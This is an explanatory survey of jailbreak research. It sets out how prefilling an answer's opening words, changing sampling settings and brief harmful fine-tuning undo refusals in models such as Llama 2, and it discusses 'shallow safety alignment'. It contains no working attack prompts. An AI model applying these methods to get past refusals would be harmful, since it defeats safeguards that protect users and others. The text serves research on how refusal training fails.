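# Structural and semantic jailbreaks, and what each reveals about how language models learn to refuse

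## How does a language model produce a refusal, and where can an attack intervene?

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Companies that offer these models to the public train them to refuse some requests, such as those for malware or help with a burglary. A jailbreak is any method that makes a model trained this way give help it would normally refuse. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026), in *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, trace the word to mobile phones, where it means removing the manufacturer's restrictions.

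Research on jailbreaks has grown quickly since 2023. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi et al., 2026) reviewed 932 security papers and counted 2,521 distinct attacks on language models, more than half of them jailbreaks. Most of this work measures how often attacks succeed, but the successes are also evidence about what a model learns when it learns to refuse. Safety training might give a model something like a value, a general disposition against causing harm, or it might teach little more than a habit of producing refusal text in familiar situations. Some attacks interfere with how the model writes its answer, and others reword the request. These two kinds of attack act on different parts of the system, so comparing them can help distinguish between the two possibilities.

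### From a request to a refusal

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a user asks Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta, for detailed instructions for breaking into someone's house. The model's reply opens with "I cannot fulfill your request" and runs to 325 tokens.

Before the model computes anything, software uses a chat template to turn the conversation into a single sequence of tokens. As Lambert (2025) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the template gives every message a role: *system* for the operator's standing instructions, *user* for the person and *assistant* for the model. Special marker tokens show where each message starts and stops. The sequence ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. A model needs training to treat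 this layout as a cue to answer. Without it, in Lambert's example, a model might follow a question about the capital of France with the same question about Germany and then Italy.

The network then processes the whole sequence and produces a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard function, the softmax, turns these scores into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is a setting called the temperature, then

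$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose a model has only three possible first tokens, "I", "Breaking" and "The", with logits of 5, 3 and 1. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 87, 12 and 2 per cent. Halving the temperature raises the probability of "I" to about 98 per cent, and raising it above 1 shifts probability towards the other two tokens. At any temperature above zero, every token keeps some probability of being chosen.

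Next, a sampling rule picks one token. The simplest rule always picks the most likely token. More often, the software discards the least likely tokens and draws at random from the rest, in proportion to their probabilities. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of candidates, while top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities reach a chosen total. Because the draw is random, the same model can give different answers to the same request.

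The model appends the chosen token to the sequence and runs the computation again. After "I", the token "cannot" may be very likely, and after "I cannot", a verb such as "help" or "fulfill" may be. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end of its turn.

Write $x$ for everything in the sequence before the answer begins, $y$ for the answer, $y_t$ for its $t$-th token and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before that one. For a model $\pi$ with weights $\theta$ (the numbers that training adjusts), the probability of a complete answer, when the software samples directly from the model's probabilities, is a product with one factor per token:

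$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{|y|} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If "I" has probability 0.87 and "cannot" has probability 0.95 after "I", an answer opens with these two tokens about 83 per cent of the time. Each token's probability depends on the answer so far, so an early token affects the probabilities of all the later ones. The formula has no term for where the earlier tokens $y_{<t}$ came from, so the model computes the same probabilities whether it sampled them itself or somebody else typed them in.

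A commercial chatbot also has filters around this loop. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju describe some that check the request before the model sees it, and others that check the answer while the model is writing or after it has finished. An output filter may stop the answer, replace it with a refusal, or make the model try again, so the refusal a user sees may come from a separate program. When an attack fails against a product, one of these filters may have blocked it, in which case the failure is weak evidence of what the model itself would have done.

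### How training makes the refusal likely

A base model has learned only to predict text from a very large collection, which includes harmful material. Further training, usually in more than one stage, turns it into an aligned model, one that is helpful and refuses harmful requests.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect example conversations, among them harmful requests paired with refusals, and adjust the weights so that the example answers become more probable. The quantity to minimise is the sum of the negative log-probabilities of the answer's tokens:

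$$-\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This is the same loss that trained the base model. As Lambert notes, developers leave the request's tokens out of the sum so that the model learns to write answers rather than users' questions. For the burglary request, each training step slightly raises the probability of "I", of "cannot" after "I", and so on through the refusal.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people or other models choose the better of two answers to a request. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer $y$ to a request $x$ a score $r(x, y)$ that predicts these choices. The probability that a judge prefers answer $y_c$ to answer $y_r$ is $\sigma(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the optimiser makes high-scoring answers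 more likely. Whereas fine-tuning on examples trains the model towards one fixed text token by token, RLHF scores the answer as a whole, and the model also learns from low scores what to avoid.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same comparisons but needs no separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and measures both changes against a frozen earlier copy of the model, called the reference model.

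A reward model is only an approximation of what people want. A language model that pursues its score without restraint can end up writing repetitive or nonsensical text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the reference model:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions $P$ and $Q$, it is the sum of $P \log(P/Q)$ over all outcomes, and it is zero only when the two are identical. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference model. According to Lambert, this reference is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning, though people often describe it as the base model. He also notes that many recipes for training models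 to reason at length drop the penalty altogether.

The objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives on the way to DPO:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. The ideal result of this kind of training is thus the reference model with its answers reweighted. If a refusal outscores a harmful answer by $5\beta$, the odds in favour of the refusal grow by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148. That is a large shift, yet the harmful answer keeps some probability as long as the reference model gave it any. Real training only approximates this optimum. Still, the formula fits what Dhahbi and Thimmaraju put in words: safety mechanisms suppress harmful knowledge and do not remove it.

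### Two classes of attack

An attacker who wants a different $y$ can change $x$, or can leave $x$ alone and interfere with how the system produces $y$.

Semantic attacks change $x$ by altering the wording, framing or argument of the request, and leave the generation process unchanged. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) sorts prompt-based attacks into seven families, including fictional scenarios, claims to special authority, persuasion and encoding. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) defines a jailbreak as a failure of invariance, in which a change of surface form stops the model from refusing even though the harmful intent stays the same. The usual explanations are competing objectives, where the objective of being helpful outweighs that of being safe, and mismatched generalisation, where safety training does not cover everything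 the model can do.

Structural attacks leave $x$ unchanged. In one kind, the attacker supplies the first words of the model's answer $y$, called a prefill, and the model continues from them. Another changes how the software samples tokens but leaves their probabilities unchanged. A third alters the logits before sampling. Qi and colleagues connect the success of such attacks to shallow safety alignment, their term for safety training that changes the model's behaviour mainly over the first few tokens of the answer.

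The division between structural and semantic jailbreaks has a basis in how these networks compute. In a language model of the usual design, the internal state at each position depends only on that position and the ones before it. Kwon (2026) points out in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* that the model's internal state at the last token of the request is therefore identical, bit for bit, with and without a prefill, because the prefill's tokens come later. This means a prefill cannot work by disguising the request, though a reworded request might, since it changes the text from which the model builds that state. The two classes are useful as experiments because they hold different things constant.

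| Intervention point | Class | Access needed | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording, framing or argument of the request | Semantic | An ordinary chat window | The generation procedure and the weights |
| Opening of the answer (prefill) | Structural | An interface that accepts a partly written answer, or a private copy of the model | The request, the model's processing of it, the sampling rule and the weights |
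| Sampling rule | Structural | Control over the sampling settings | The request, the weights, and the logits for any given context |
| Logits | Structural | A way to change token scores, usually on a private copy of the model | The request, the model's processing of it, and the weights |

Attacks that retrain the model on harmful examples, or that edit its weights or internal activations, are neither structural nor semantic jailbreaks. They produce a different model, whose behavior is only indirect evidence about the original.

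Prefilling began as an ordinary feature. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended it to developers for skipping preambles, enforcing a format and keeping a character consistent in role-play. Classmethod's *I tried two patterns of Structured outputs with the Claude API* (2026) reports that the newest Claude models no longer supported it by April 2026. *SoK* (2025), a systematic review of work on prompt security, classes sampling exploits as grey-box attacks because they require control of the sampling settings but no access to the weights. Anyone who runs an open-weight model privately has every kind of access in the table.

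Researchers study structural attacks mostly on open models, often small ones. Kwon's main experiments used models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, with checks at 7 and 14 billion, and Qi and colleagues used 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Gemma. Semantic attacks need only a chat window, so researchers can test them on the strongest commercial systems, including their filters. Differences in the published results between the two classes of attack may therefore partly reflect differences between the models tested.

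### Counting successes

The standard measure for both classes is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful answer under a given attack. Qi and colleagues used HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, and had OpenAI's GPT-4 judge the answers. They call the same share without an attack the harmfulness rate, which serves as a baseline.

The figure depends heavily on who or what judges the answers. Kwon detected refusals by matching answers against a fixed list of refusal phrases. This method is easy to run and repeat, but it would count an evasive or meaningless answer as compliance. Kwon therefore also checked the content of the answers that contained no refusal phrase, and found that 94 per cent of them were coherent harmful text on the one small model tested this way. Phrase matching caused little error there, though it could cause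 more elsewhere.

A yes-or-no verdict also hides partial answers, such as a refusal that still reveals half of the information. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju ran 3,312 tests on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three commercial models from 2025, and graded each answer on a four-level scale. The attacks had a success rate of 22.6 per cent when each answer counted as either a success or a failure, and 52.7 per cent when answers were weighted by severity, with partial credit for partial leaks. The second figure measures something different and depends on how much credit a partial leak gets, so it is not simply a correction of the first. But a gap that wide is a good reason to check how two papers scored their answers before comparing their success rates.

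### Cases that straddle the line

Some attacks are hard to classify as acting on either $x$ or $y$. The best known are machine-optimised suffixes, strings of often unreadable tokens that a search program finds and the attacker adds to the end of a request. They change the input $x$, but as Qi and colleagues explain, the search usually selects them because they make a compliant opening to $y$ more likely. On their account, suffixes, prefills and repeated random sampling all exploit the same weakness, which is that a refusal depends on its opening tokens.

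Published classifications disagree about where suffixes belong:

- *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) separates token-level attacks, which search over individual tokens, from prompt-level attacks, which work through meaning. Suffixes and persuasion end up on opposite sides.
- Yi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models*, divide attacks by how much of the model the attacker can see. They put suffixes among the attacks that use the model's gradients, and changes to decoding among those that use its logits.
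- Iyer and colleagues use two schemes at once. The best-known suffix method counts as a way of generating attacks in one, and as obfuscation of the input in the other.

If attacks are sorted by where they intervene, a suffix counts as semantic, which is awkward because the added text may be meaningless to a human reader. A suffix is part of the request and can change how the model processes it, which a prefill cannot do. A successful suffix is therefore weaker evidence than a successful prefill that the opening of the answer alone decides the outcome. It is also weak evidence about how well a model resists arguments, because the suffix contains no argument.

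An attacker can also put a request into a cipher, or into a language that is rare in the training data. This changes $x$ but does not interfere with generation, so the attack is semantic under the rule, even though it neither argues nor reframes. It tests whether safety training extends to an unfamiliar form of the same content. If the model complies, it may have failed to detect the harm, or it may have detected it and answered anyway. The success rate alone does not distinguish between these explanations.

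Forced output formats come closer to the structural class. Many providers let a developer require an answer to follow a fixed layout. For instance, Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models* describes a setting that requires the response to conform to a schema the developer supplies. Software commonly enforces such a schema by ruling out, at each step, every token that would break it. This is a structural intervention, even when the purpose is harmless, because it changes the set of tokens the sampling rule may choose from. If the model also receives the schema as text, the schema becomes part of $x$, so one feature can act on both sides of the formula. Providers have not treated all of these features alike. Anthropic's release notes for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 state that these models reject requests that force a call to an external tool, but still support output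 constrained by a schema.

An attacker can blur the boundary between $x$ and $y$ by filling the input with a long run of invented exchanges in which an assistant complies, then putting the real request at the end. All of this text is part of $x$ because it comes before the answer begins, but some of it is in the assistant's role, and only marker tokens separate those earlier answers from the current one. In an ordinary conversation, too, the model's first answer becomes part of $x$ for the second. The invented answers therefore resemble a prefill that stops just before the current turn. The attack counts as semantic because the attacker doesn't write any of the current answer, but it may exploit the model's tendency to continue a pattern already in the text, as a prefill does.

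In *From Attack Surfaces to Actual Operations*, Zhou, Sun and Meng sort 43 jailbreak methods by the weakness each one exploits, mainly separating weaknesses that come from training from those that come from the generation process. Overlaps are common, and the best-known suffix method, a cipher attack and an attack built on many example dialogues all appear in both groups.

Other taxonomies sort attacks differently. Yi and colleagues divide them by the access they require, which helps a company work out who could carry one out. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju sort them by the defence they get past, which helps an engineer decide what to repair. *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (2025) has the scheme closest to the structural and semantic classes. It separates attacks on the prompt, on inference and on the model, but places gradient-based methods at the model level. This report sorts attacks by where they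 intervene, in order to learn from what each attack leaves unchanged.

This choice leaves the structural side of the comparison with much less research to draw on. Of the 430 attack types in Iyer and colleagues' catalogue, 316 are jailbreaks that bypass safety training and only 6 come under decoding manipulation, the category closest to the structural class. The first group appears in 712 papers and the second in 44. The boundaries between categories are also uncertain. When two annotators labelled the same 115 attacks, they agreed on the attack's target and technique 86 per cent of the time. When the team repeated part of the classification with a different language model, most of the disagreements concerned technique.

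### Three views of what refusal training leaves behind

On the *output-pattern view*, safety training teaches a model little more than to produce refusal text in familiar situations. If this view is right, structural attacks should succeed easily, because once an attack prevents the usual refusal text, nothing else stops the model from complying. The success of a semantic attack should depend on how far the request departs from the training examples, regardless of how good its argument is.

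The *recognition-without-control view* holds that the model represents harm well, but that this representation has only weak control over its answer. If this is right, a model under a structural attack should comply even though its internal activations still mark the request as harmful. The same should happen in many semantic attacks, which reword the request.

The *value view* holds that safety training can give a model a general disposition to avoid harm that guides its behaviour in new situations. If a structural attack starts a harmful answer for such a model, the model should tend to switch to a refusal partway through. Against a semantic attack, it should respond to the harm at stake and refuse, even if the wording or framing never appeared in its training.

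## Why does fixing the opening words of an answer undo a refusal?

The usual explanation is that safety training changes a model mainly at the start of its answers, so an attacker who writes the start skips most of what the training changed. Qi and colleagues proposed this in June 2024, in a paper later named one of three Outstanding Papers at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. As they acknowledge, several well-known jailbreaks already exploited the weakness, and other researchers had found, outside the context of safety, that aligned and base models differ less as an answer gets longer. Qi and colleagues contributed the name "shallow safety alignment" and several tests for the pattern. They call alignment deep if the model can recover after its answer has started harmfully.

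Most of Qi and colleagues' evidence comes from the base and aligned versions of Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, which are now old. They chose these models because they judged the models' safety training to be closest to that of the leading commercial systems of the time. The comparison also requires the weights of both the base and aligned versions, which companies rarely release for their commercial models.

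### A refusal opening on a model that never learned to refuse

These models start nearly all their refusals with the same few words. On the 330 harmful requests in the HEx-PHI benchmark, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1 per cent of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma-1.1-7B-IT began 96.7 per cent with "I am unable".

This could be a quirk of style with no bearing on safety. To test this, Qi and colleagues took the two base models, which had no safety training, prefilled their answers with a refusal opening, and let each model write the rest. The table gives the percentage of answers that the judge, GPT-4, scored as harmful.

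| Opening supplied to the base model | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I cannot" | 16.4 | 8.7 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

With no prefill, the aligned version of Llama gave harmful answers to 0 per cent of the requests, and the aligned version of Gemma to 2.1 per cent. On this benchmark, a base model whose answer began with the right five words was therefore about as safe as a model that had gone through full safety training.

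Qi and colleagues attribute this to ordinary text prediction. People who write "I apologize, but I cannot" seldom go on to do what they have just declined to do, and a base model will have learned that pattern from its training text. The differences between rows fit this explanation. "I apologize" alone could introduce many things, including a late but helpful reply, and Llama still gave a harmful answer after it 14.4 per cent of the time. Adding "but I cannot" rules out most of those continuations, and the figure fell to 2.1 per cent.

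The scoring makes the base models look somewhat safer than they were. The judge graded each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful, so an answer that rambled or gave partial help counted as safe. Even with no prefill, the base models scored below 5 on 31 and 15 per cent of the requests, although nobody had trained them to refuse. But this can't explain the drop from 68.6 to 2.1 per cent, because the same judge scored both.

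The experiment shows that a training process could get nearly the full benchmark score by making a few refusal words likely at the start of the answer, without changing anything after them. Finding out whether real safety training relies on this shortcut requires examining the aligned models.

### Where the aligned model differs from the base model

If training took the shortcut, an aligned model should differ from its base model at the start of an answer and resemble it later on. Refusals are no use for checking this, because the interesting case is what the aligned model would do in the middle of a harmful answer, which it almost never writes by itself. Qi and colleagues therefore had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, write a harmful answer to each of the 330 requests. They fed these answers to both versions of each model and, at every position $k$, compared the two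 sets of next-token probabilities:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

Here $x$ is the request and $y_{<k}$ is the harmful answer before token $k$. Both models are given the same text, and each assigns a probability to every possible next token without generating any text.

As an invented example, suppose that at the first position the aligned model starts a refusal with probability 0.99 and the base model with probability 0.10. If we count only two outcomes, refusing and anything else, the KL divergence is about 2.2. Suppose also that fifty tokens into the harmful answer, the aligned model would break off and refuse with probability 0.01 and the base model with probability 0.001. The divergence there is about 0.014, roughly 160 times smaller.

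For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence between the aligned model and the base model, which has no safety training, was much higher over the first few tokens of a harmful answer than over later ones. Deep into the answer, the two models' predictions were close. Where their predictions match, the models behave the same way, so if the base model would continue burglary instructions at token fifty, the aligned model would too.

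This curve is not enough evidence on its own, for two reasons. First, KL divergence picks up every difference between two models, including tone and layout, so the early peak is not purely a measure of safety. Second, small differences add up over a long answer. In the invented example, the aligned model's 1 in 100 chance of breaking off at each token barely shows on the curve, yet over 100 tokens it would break off 63 per cent of the time, and the base model only 10 per cent. The aligned model could therefore recover fairly often even if the tail of the curve is nearly flat. Measuring how often it recovers requires starting a harmful answer and letting the model continue it.

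### What one forced token can release

Qi and colleagues describe an extreme case that shows what to expect. Let $h$ be a harmful answer, $h_1$ its first token and $h_{>1}$ all the rest. The probability of the whole answer is

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x) \times \pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

If training drives the first factor to 0 and leaves the second at 1, the product is 0, so the model never gives the harmful answer. But if an attacker writes the first token, $h_1$, into the answer, the first factor no longer matters, and the model supplies the rest with probability 1.

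No real model reaches these extremes, but the same thing happens in milder form. One model might start a harmful answer once in 1,000 tries and always finish what it starts. Another might have an even chance of stopping at each of the first ten tokens, and so get through all ten about once in 1,024 tries. Both refuse about 99.9 per cent of the time, so they are nearly impossible to tell apart in ordinary testing. If the first token is forced, the first model gives the harmful answer every time, while the second does so about once in 512 tries. Forcing five tokens raises the second model's rate only to 1 in 32.

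This is why shallow alignment can look safe in tests before release. A refusal rate measures the product of all the factors, so it doesn't show how much training changed each one. A prefill removes the early factors, so the later ones can be measured separately.

### Starting the answer for the model

The prefill test used the same harmful answers. Qi and colleagues gave the aligned model a request and the first $k$ tokens of the matching answer, then let it continue. With no tokens supplied, Llama-2-7B-Chat almost never gave a harmful answer. The attack success rate was 42.1 per cent with 5 tokens, 51.5 with 10, 56.1 with 20 and 57.0 with 40.

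Most of the rise came from the first five tokens, which is three or four English words. An opening that short can hardly contain any of the harmful information, so the model must have supplied it. Another 35 tokens added only 15 percentage points, and the last 20 of them added less than one. As the KL curve would suggest, most of the resistance is at the very start of the answer, and there is little after that.

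What happened in the other 43 per cent of cases is less clear. In some, the model may have refused after the prefill. In others, it may have written something useless, or something harmful that the judge scored below 5. The base Llama model, which has no safety training, scored only 68.6 per cent on the same requests under the same rule, not far above 57 per cent. The comparison is rough because the base model had no prefill and had to begin the answer itself.

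The figures put a loose upper limit on how readily the model recovered. If all of those 43 per cent were cases of the model changing course, and the answers were about 300 tokens long, the average chance of changing course would be roughly 0.2 per cent per token. The true figure may well be lower, since some of those answers probably failed for other reasons. At the first token, by contrast, the same model began a refusal nearly every time.

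In the base-model experiment, a refusal opening made a model without safety training decline. Here, a safety-trained model complied after a compliant opening. In both cases, the continuation depended more on the opening than on how the model had been trained.

### A few training steps are enough to remove it

Fine-tuning provides a third line of evidence. This evidence is indirect because fine-tuning changes the weights, but how quickly the refusals disappear is still informative.

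Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on a small set of harmful requests paired with harmful answers. Before training, the model gave harmful answers to 1.5 per cent of the test requests. After two updates to the weights the figure was 22.4 per cent, after four it was 76.4, and after six it was 87.9. The full training run was much longer and ended at 88.9 per cent, so the first six updates caused almost all of the increase. Six updates probably didn't teach the model much about causing harm. It more likely had the knowledge already, and the updates removed what kept the model from using it.

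They also measured where in the answer fine-tuning had its effect. If an aligned model gives the first token of a harmful answer a probability of 0.001, the loss there (the negative log-probability) is 6.9. A later token with a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.7. Training makes larger updates where the loss is higher, so it should affect the opening most. As expected, the loss was higher and the updates were larger over the first few tokens, and the fine-tuned model moved further from the original there than it did later in the answer.

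A pattern like this could still be a side effect, so Qi and colleagues tried to prevent it. They changed the training objective so that the update for the token at position $t$ gets a weight of

$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\big(\beta_t\,[\log \pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})]\big)$$

where $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$ is the original model, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more likely than it was originally. The constant $\beta_t$ decides how fast. If a token's probability has grown tenfold, a $\beta_t$ of 2 cuts its weight to about 0.02, which nearly stops further change, while a $\beta_t$ of 0.1 leaves it at about 0.89.

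With the weak setting at every position, the harmful training still worked, and the model ended with 86.2 per cent harmful answers. With stronger settings on the first five tokens only, it ended with 4.6 per cent. The two runs differed only in how strongly the first five positions were constrained, so for this model those positions determined whether the refusals survived. The exact size of the effect is less certain. When Qi and colleagues left out the gradual start to the training, the protected model reached 29.1 per cent, which is still far below the unprotected figure but well above 4.6 per cent.

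Harmless training data can weaken refusals too. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the same Llama model on two everyday tasks, writing database queries and summarising chats. Ten updates raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5 per cent to 13.6 per cent after training on queries and 22.1 per cent after training on summaries. More than 600 updates raised the rates only slightly further, to 14.9 and 25.5 per cent.

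They suggest that the opening tokens are responsible here as well. Alignment training had led the model to assign a very high probability to a cheerful stock phrase at the start of a reply to a normal request, but the examples for these tasks began directly with the answer. Training on them therefore produced large updates at the first few positions, which may have disturbed the refusal phrases that also belong there. This is a hypothesis, and the results for Gemma give it little support. After training on the same tasks, Gemma's rate of harmful answers was at most 2.8 per cent, compared with 1.8 per cent before. This may be because Gemma's training used smaller updates, but the experiment did not test that.

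### Newer models

Safety training has changed a good deal since Llama-2-7B-Chat was released in 2023, but the weakness has lasted. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) tested 50 open-weight models and found every model family vulnerable. Larger models were generally no more robust than smaller ones, although some reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, resisted generic prefills. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, November 2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a recent open-weight model, complied with 0.3 per cent of harmful requests put to it directly, and with up to 99.4 per cent when the researchers wrote the opening of its answer.

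The 99.4 per cent figure and the 57 per cent for Llama 2 don't show that models have become more fragile, because the tests used different requests, judges and prefills, and the higher figure is a maximum. The contrast within the newer model is more informative. It refuses 99.7 per cent of direct requests, which is excellent by the usual measure, but that ability gave it almost no protection once the answer had begun.

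The partial resistance of some reasoning models is harder to interpret. These models write some text before the answer, so they may settle whether to comply before the answer begins. *ShallowDefend* (2026) shows how training can move that point. Its model first writes an assessment of the conversation, then a token that records its decision. The KL divergence between versions of this model with and without safety training is spread over the assessment, peaks around the decision token and then gradually disappears. An early peak is therefore not inevitable, but the two versions still converge after the decision, just as Llama's two versions did after the opening. Moving the decision later is useful because it makes the decision harder to skip with a few words, but it does not make the model keep checking what it is writing.

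The paper's results also support the earlier warning about what KL divergence measures. Both trained versions differ sharply from the base model at the first token and stay different throughout, because only the base model starts answering immediately. A researcher who compared only the safety-trained version with the base model could mistake this difference in format for deep alignment.

According to Anthropic's reference pages for developers, a request that contains a prefill returns an error if the hosted model no longer supports prefills. This protects the service but doesn't change the model's weights, so the error is not evidence that the model would have refused if it had received the prefill.

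### What the opening does and does not settle

In these experiments, whether the models refused depended on the opening words of the answer. This is evidence against the value view, at least for these models. If that view were right, a model made to begin a harmful answer would switch to refusing partway through, and Llama-2-7B-Chat often didn't. Training on examples that break off a harmful answer can teach a model to make that switch. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) takes this shallowness of refusal as established and looks for its cause in how models learn.

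The finding is less certain to hold beyond these cases. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes the evidence as compatible with the shallow alignment hypothesis "in selected models and settings", and warns against concluding that safety as a whole is merely a filter added on top. Qi and colleagues also say that shallow alignment does not explain every vulnerability. In semantic attacks, the model chooses its own opening words, and the fact that the rest of the answer follows the opening does not explain why something about the request led the model to choose compliant ones.

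These experiments also don't separate the output-pattern view from the recognition-without-control view. Qi and colleagues measured only the models' output probabilities and the text that followed, and both views predict that a prefill will succeed and that the KL curve will peak early. Kwon's point that a prefill cannot change how the model processes the request narrows the possibilities a little. If Llama-2-7B-Chat normally recognised these requests as harmful before it began to answer, it also did so in the 57 per cent of cases where it went on to help. Testing whether it did, and whether the recognition lasted while it wrote the answer, would require examining its internal activations.

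## What do changes to sampling and token probabilities show?

An attacker can change how the software picks tokens, or change the tokens' probabilities, instead of writing the opening of an answer. These attacks provide evidence of how likely the alternatives to a refusal are and what the model writes when one of them is picked.

### Two possible openings

Suppose a model can open its answer in only two ways, with a refusal or with compliance, and the refusal's logit is higher by 4. These numbers are an illustration, not a measurement of any model. At temperature $T$, the probability of the compliant opening is

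$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{4/T}}$$

The probability of a compliant opening is 0.03 per cent at a temperature of 0.5, 1.8 per cent at 1 and 11.9 per cent at 2, although the weights and logits are the same in all three cases. At a temperature of 1, a tester who tries the request once will probably see a refusal, but one who makes 100 independent draws has a chance of $1 - (1 - 0.018)^{100}$, or about 84 per cent, of getting at least one compliant opening.

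Top-k sampling with $k = 2$ keeps both the refusal and the compliant opening, however improbable one of them is. Top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.9 keeps only the refusal, which has 98.2 per cent of the probability by itself, so the model never samples the compliant opening. At a temperature of 2, the refusal's share falls to 88.1 per cent. If the software applies the temperature before top-p, it keeps both openings, and about one draw in eight produces compliance.

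Real models choose among thousands of possible first tokens and then keep choosing, so they may not behave like the toy case. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests, with five runs at each of four temperatures. The share of requests on which the verdict changed between runs rose from 7.8 per cent at temperature 0 to 19.4 per cent at temperature 1, which fits the toy case. Hardware rounding differences and an inconsistent judge explain at least some of the changes at temperature 0. But the models complied least often at temperature 1, where the toy case would have them comply most often.

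Larsen suggests that sampling at a high temperature produces less coherent text, which may not engage with the request. Another possible reason is that raising the temperature moves any two options towards equal odds, which makes refusals more likely on requests that a model usually grants. Larsen's set included some requests of this sort, since the compliance rate for copyrighted material was 45.9 per cent.

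### What top-p and top-k measure

Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, used the difference between the two rules to study safety training. Their program, BOA, takes a model, a request and a sampling rule, and searches for a harmful answer that the rule could produce. The answer must be at least one ten-thousandth as likely as a typical answer of the same length. They ran BOA on 128 harmful requests, for up to ten minutes each, with eight open models at their default sampling settings. The table gives the percentage of requests for which plain repeated sampling and BOA each found a harmful answer.

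| Model | Plain sampling | BOA |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 (7B) | 91.4 | 95.3 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 32.0 | 34.4 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 11.7 | 24.2 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 (32B) | 14.1 | 16.4 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 10.9 | 13.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 (72B) | 4.7 | 7.8 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 3.9 | 7.0 |

They then changed the sampling rule on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. With the model's default rule, a form of top-p, BOA found harmful answers for 24.2 per cent of requests. With top-k, it found them for more than 90 per cent of requests at every value of $k$ they tried.

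If training has put nearly all the probability on refusals, top-p will keep mostly refusal tokens, so the result under top-p measures how much probability the model assigns to refusing. Top-k can also keep very unlikely tokens, so it exposes the alternatives that training left in place. Because BOA can choose which of these to follow, a success under top-k resembles a successful prefill. The 90 per cent figure suggests that, for most requests, some non-refusing path led this model to a harmful answer, as would be expected if safety alignment is shallow.

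The figures do not measure how often a user would see a harmful answer. Lin and colleagues' threshold compares the probability of one exact answer with that of one typical answer, although they describe it as covering jailbreaks that might appear once in 10,000 answers. The total chance of a harmful answer also depends on how many different harmful answers there are. Still, for 12.5 per cent of requests, BOA found a harmful answer from Llama 3.1 that was at least as likely as a typical answer.

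Lin and colleagues also found that for 30 of the 128 requests, BOA failed under Llama 3.1's default settings but succeeded under other rules. They take this as support for the idea that safety training overfits to the default settings. But under those settings, BOA ran out of time on 89 requests and finished an unsuccessful search on only 8, so at least 22 of the 30 searches were unfinished. A longer search might have found harmful answers to those requests under the default settings too.

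Some companies now restrict these settings. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit temperature, top-p and top-k, and OpenAI's *Create chat completion* says that parameter support varies by model, particularly among newer reasoning models. With these limits, mainly people who run open-weight models can control the sampling rule, but the limits do not stop anyone from sending the same request many times.

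### Success over many attempts

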